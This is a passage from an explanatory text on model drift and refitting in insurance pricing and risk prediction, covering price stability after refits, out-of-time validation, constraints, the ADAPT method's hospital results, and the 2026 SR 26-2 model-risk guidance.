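The policy's advantage in stability is doubtful. The 95% intervals for volatility overlap almost completely, and Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds using the same years on which they tested the policy. They also treated all defaults on one year's loans as known in time to update the model for the next year, although a loan issued in December can default much later. With realistic delays, a trigger based on defaults would react more slowly.

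### Price changes after a refit

Even an accurate refit can cause trouble if it changes many prices. Customers may leave after an unexplained increase, and staff may stop trusting a model whose explanation for its prices changes every year.

Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, measured these changes on three public motor datasets with 100,000 to 184,000 policyholders each. Their measure of price changes is the mean relative dislocation, the average percentage by which a refit moves a prediction up or down. They compared a GLM with three more flexible models:

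- A generalized additive model replaces each straight line in a GLM with a smooth curve.
- An explainable boosting machine uses step functions and adds interactions between pairs of factors.
- XGBoost can combine many factors at once, so nobody can read off the effect of each one exactly.

For claim frequency, the GLM's predictions moved least on all three datasets. No model was the most accurate on all of them.

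A refit can change the explanation for a price while barely changing the price itself, for example by raising the effect of a driver's age by 10% and lowering that of the region by 9%. Côté and Côté therefore also measure how much each factor's contribution changes. The additive model was unstable mainly for very old cars, for which it had few records. The update often added interactions to the boosting machine or removed them.

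An insurer can reduce price changes by starting the new fit from the old model's predictions, so that the new model learns only a correction to them. For the boosting machine and XGBoost, this cut these changes by 30% to 88%. On a $400 premium, an average change of $40 would fall to between $5 and $28. Accuracy mostly changed by less than 1%. Keeping the old tuning settings also helped in most cases.

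The accuracy result may not hold under real drift. Côté and Côté simulated an update using a procedure for undated data, so most of the changes they measured may come from chance and the additional records. Anchoring to the old model loses little accuracy when that model is still right. But in the fleet example, an anchor that allowed only half of the necessary change would leave the average price at $281.63, still 5% too high.

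### Choices made before the shift

An analyst can use an out-of-time test to choose a model as well as to check it. For example, the insurer can fit several versions to claims from 2019 to 2022, with more or less regularization, and keep the settings that do best on 2023. This favours patterns that held through at least one change of year. The analyst should then refit the chosen version with the 2023 claims included, since the newest records are the most useful. One later year is a small sample of possible changes, so a model that predicted 2023 well may still fail in a pandemic.

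Constraints can keep a model from learning implausible effects. An insurer could require that predicted claim frequency never fall as annual mileage rises, or cap the effect of mileage beyond the range of its records. It could also require that no safety feature raise claim frequency. That rule would have reduced to zero the 6% increase that HLDI found for a traffic sign display.

A constraint needs a good reason, though. Requiring risk to fall with age would be wrong for the oldest drivers, and applying the safety-feature rule to severity would hide the higher average cost of claims from equipped cars. A constraint also cannot supply information that the records lack.

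Running a simple model alongside a complex one helps to explain a decline in performance. If both get worse by the same amount, the cause is probably something they share, such as a missing variable or harder data. If only the complex model gets worse, the finer patterns it learned from the old data are probably weakening. The insurer can then use the simple model while it refits the complex one.

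Belfanti's *When Monitoring Should Trigger Validation* shows why a replacement model needs testing too. Its example, from the software company MathWorks, uses simulated mortgages. A model that included the unemployment rate greatly overestimated defaults when unemployment jumped in April 2020. A replacement that used house prices instead avoided this problem, but it ranked borrowers less accurately and overestimated defaults in general. Replacing the first model because of one bad month might have been a mistake.

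Training can also allow for drift directly. Pretrained representations are one option, since they held up well on Stanford's health records. ADAPT, which Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, introduced in January 2026, instead prepares a regression for a range of possible futures:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form weighted averages of their coefficients, and keep those that still predict well on held-out current data.
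3. Choose the coefficients whose largest error across this set is as small as possible.

Suppose a model has one coefficient, with plausible values from 0.5 to 0.9, and the current year's data give an estimate of 0.9. If errors in both directions are equally bad, the choice that minimizes the largest possible error is 0.7, which is within 0.2 of every plausible value. Choosing 0.7 sacrifices some accuracy today to limit the error if older conditions return.

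Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The models predicted which patients with a mental-health diagnosis would attempt suicide within a year. The table shows the average AUC on 2020 data for models from successively earlier years. It also shows the share of a new model's AUC above 0.5 that models lost as they aged.

| Method | Mean AUC on 2020 data | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
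|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.881 | 2.57% | 7.65% |
| All years pooled | 0.846 | 5.14% | 12.1% |
| Current year only | 0.829 | not given | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.808 | 3.47% | 5.16% |

If a new model had an AUC of 0.85, ADAPT's eight-year loss would lower it to 0.823 and the pooled model's to 0.808. Maximin, which guards against the worst case without requiring a good fit to current data, lost the least over eight years but was the least accurate. ADAPT also did better than pooling when Xiong and colleagues applied the models to 2020 data from Duke University's hospitals, with a mean AUC of 0.800 against 0.771.

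These are good results for a period that included a new coding system and the start of the pandemic. But all the methods were linear, and AUC doesn't show whether the predicted risks were correct. Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that ADAPT assumes future changes will resemble past ones.

That assumption doesn't suit a steady trend. If the equipped share of the fleet has been 10%, 20% and 30%, no weighted average of the corresponding models describes a fleet with 60%. ADAPT would protect the insurer against a return to fewer equipped cars, which is the less likely direction. A trend adjustment would at least move the estimate in the right direction.

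### What supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it jointly.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) is not binding. It states that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it, although regulators may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

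The guidance covers most of the steps in this section but doesn't require any of them. It mentions out-of-time tests during development, comparison with other models, and regular comparison of predictions with outcomes. When a model's performance differs meaningfully from expectations, banks should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. The guidance sets no numerical threshold, such as a PSI of 0.25, and no schedule. How often a bank checks a model should depend on the model's purpose and importance, and on when new data arrive.

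Under the guidance, complexity is also a source of risk, so a bank should expect to test a deep network more thoroughly than a simple regression with the same purpose. Models from outside vendors also need monitoring, even if the vendor won't reveal how they work. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but the OCC (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative systems.

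SR 26-2 doesn't apply to insurers. US states regulate insurance prices, and their laws generally require rates that are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An outdated model can make rates too high for one group and too low for another, as in the fleet example. In many states an insurer also has to file new rates with the regulator before using them, which makes each refit more expensive and keeps the old prices in force longer.
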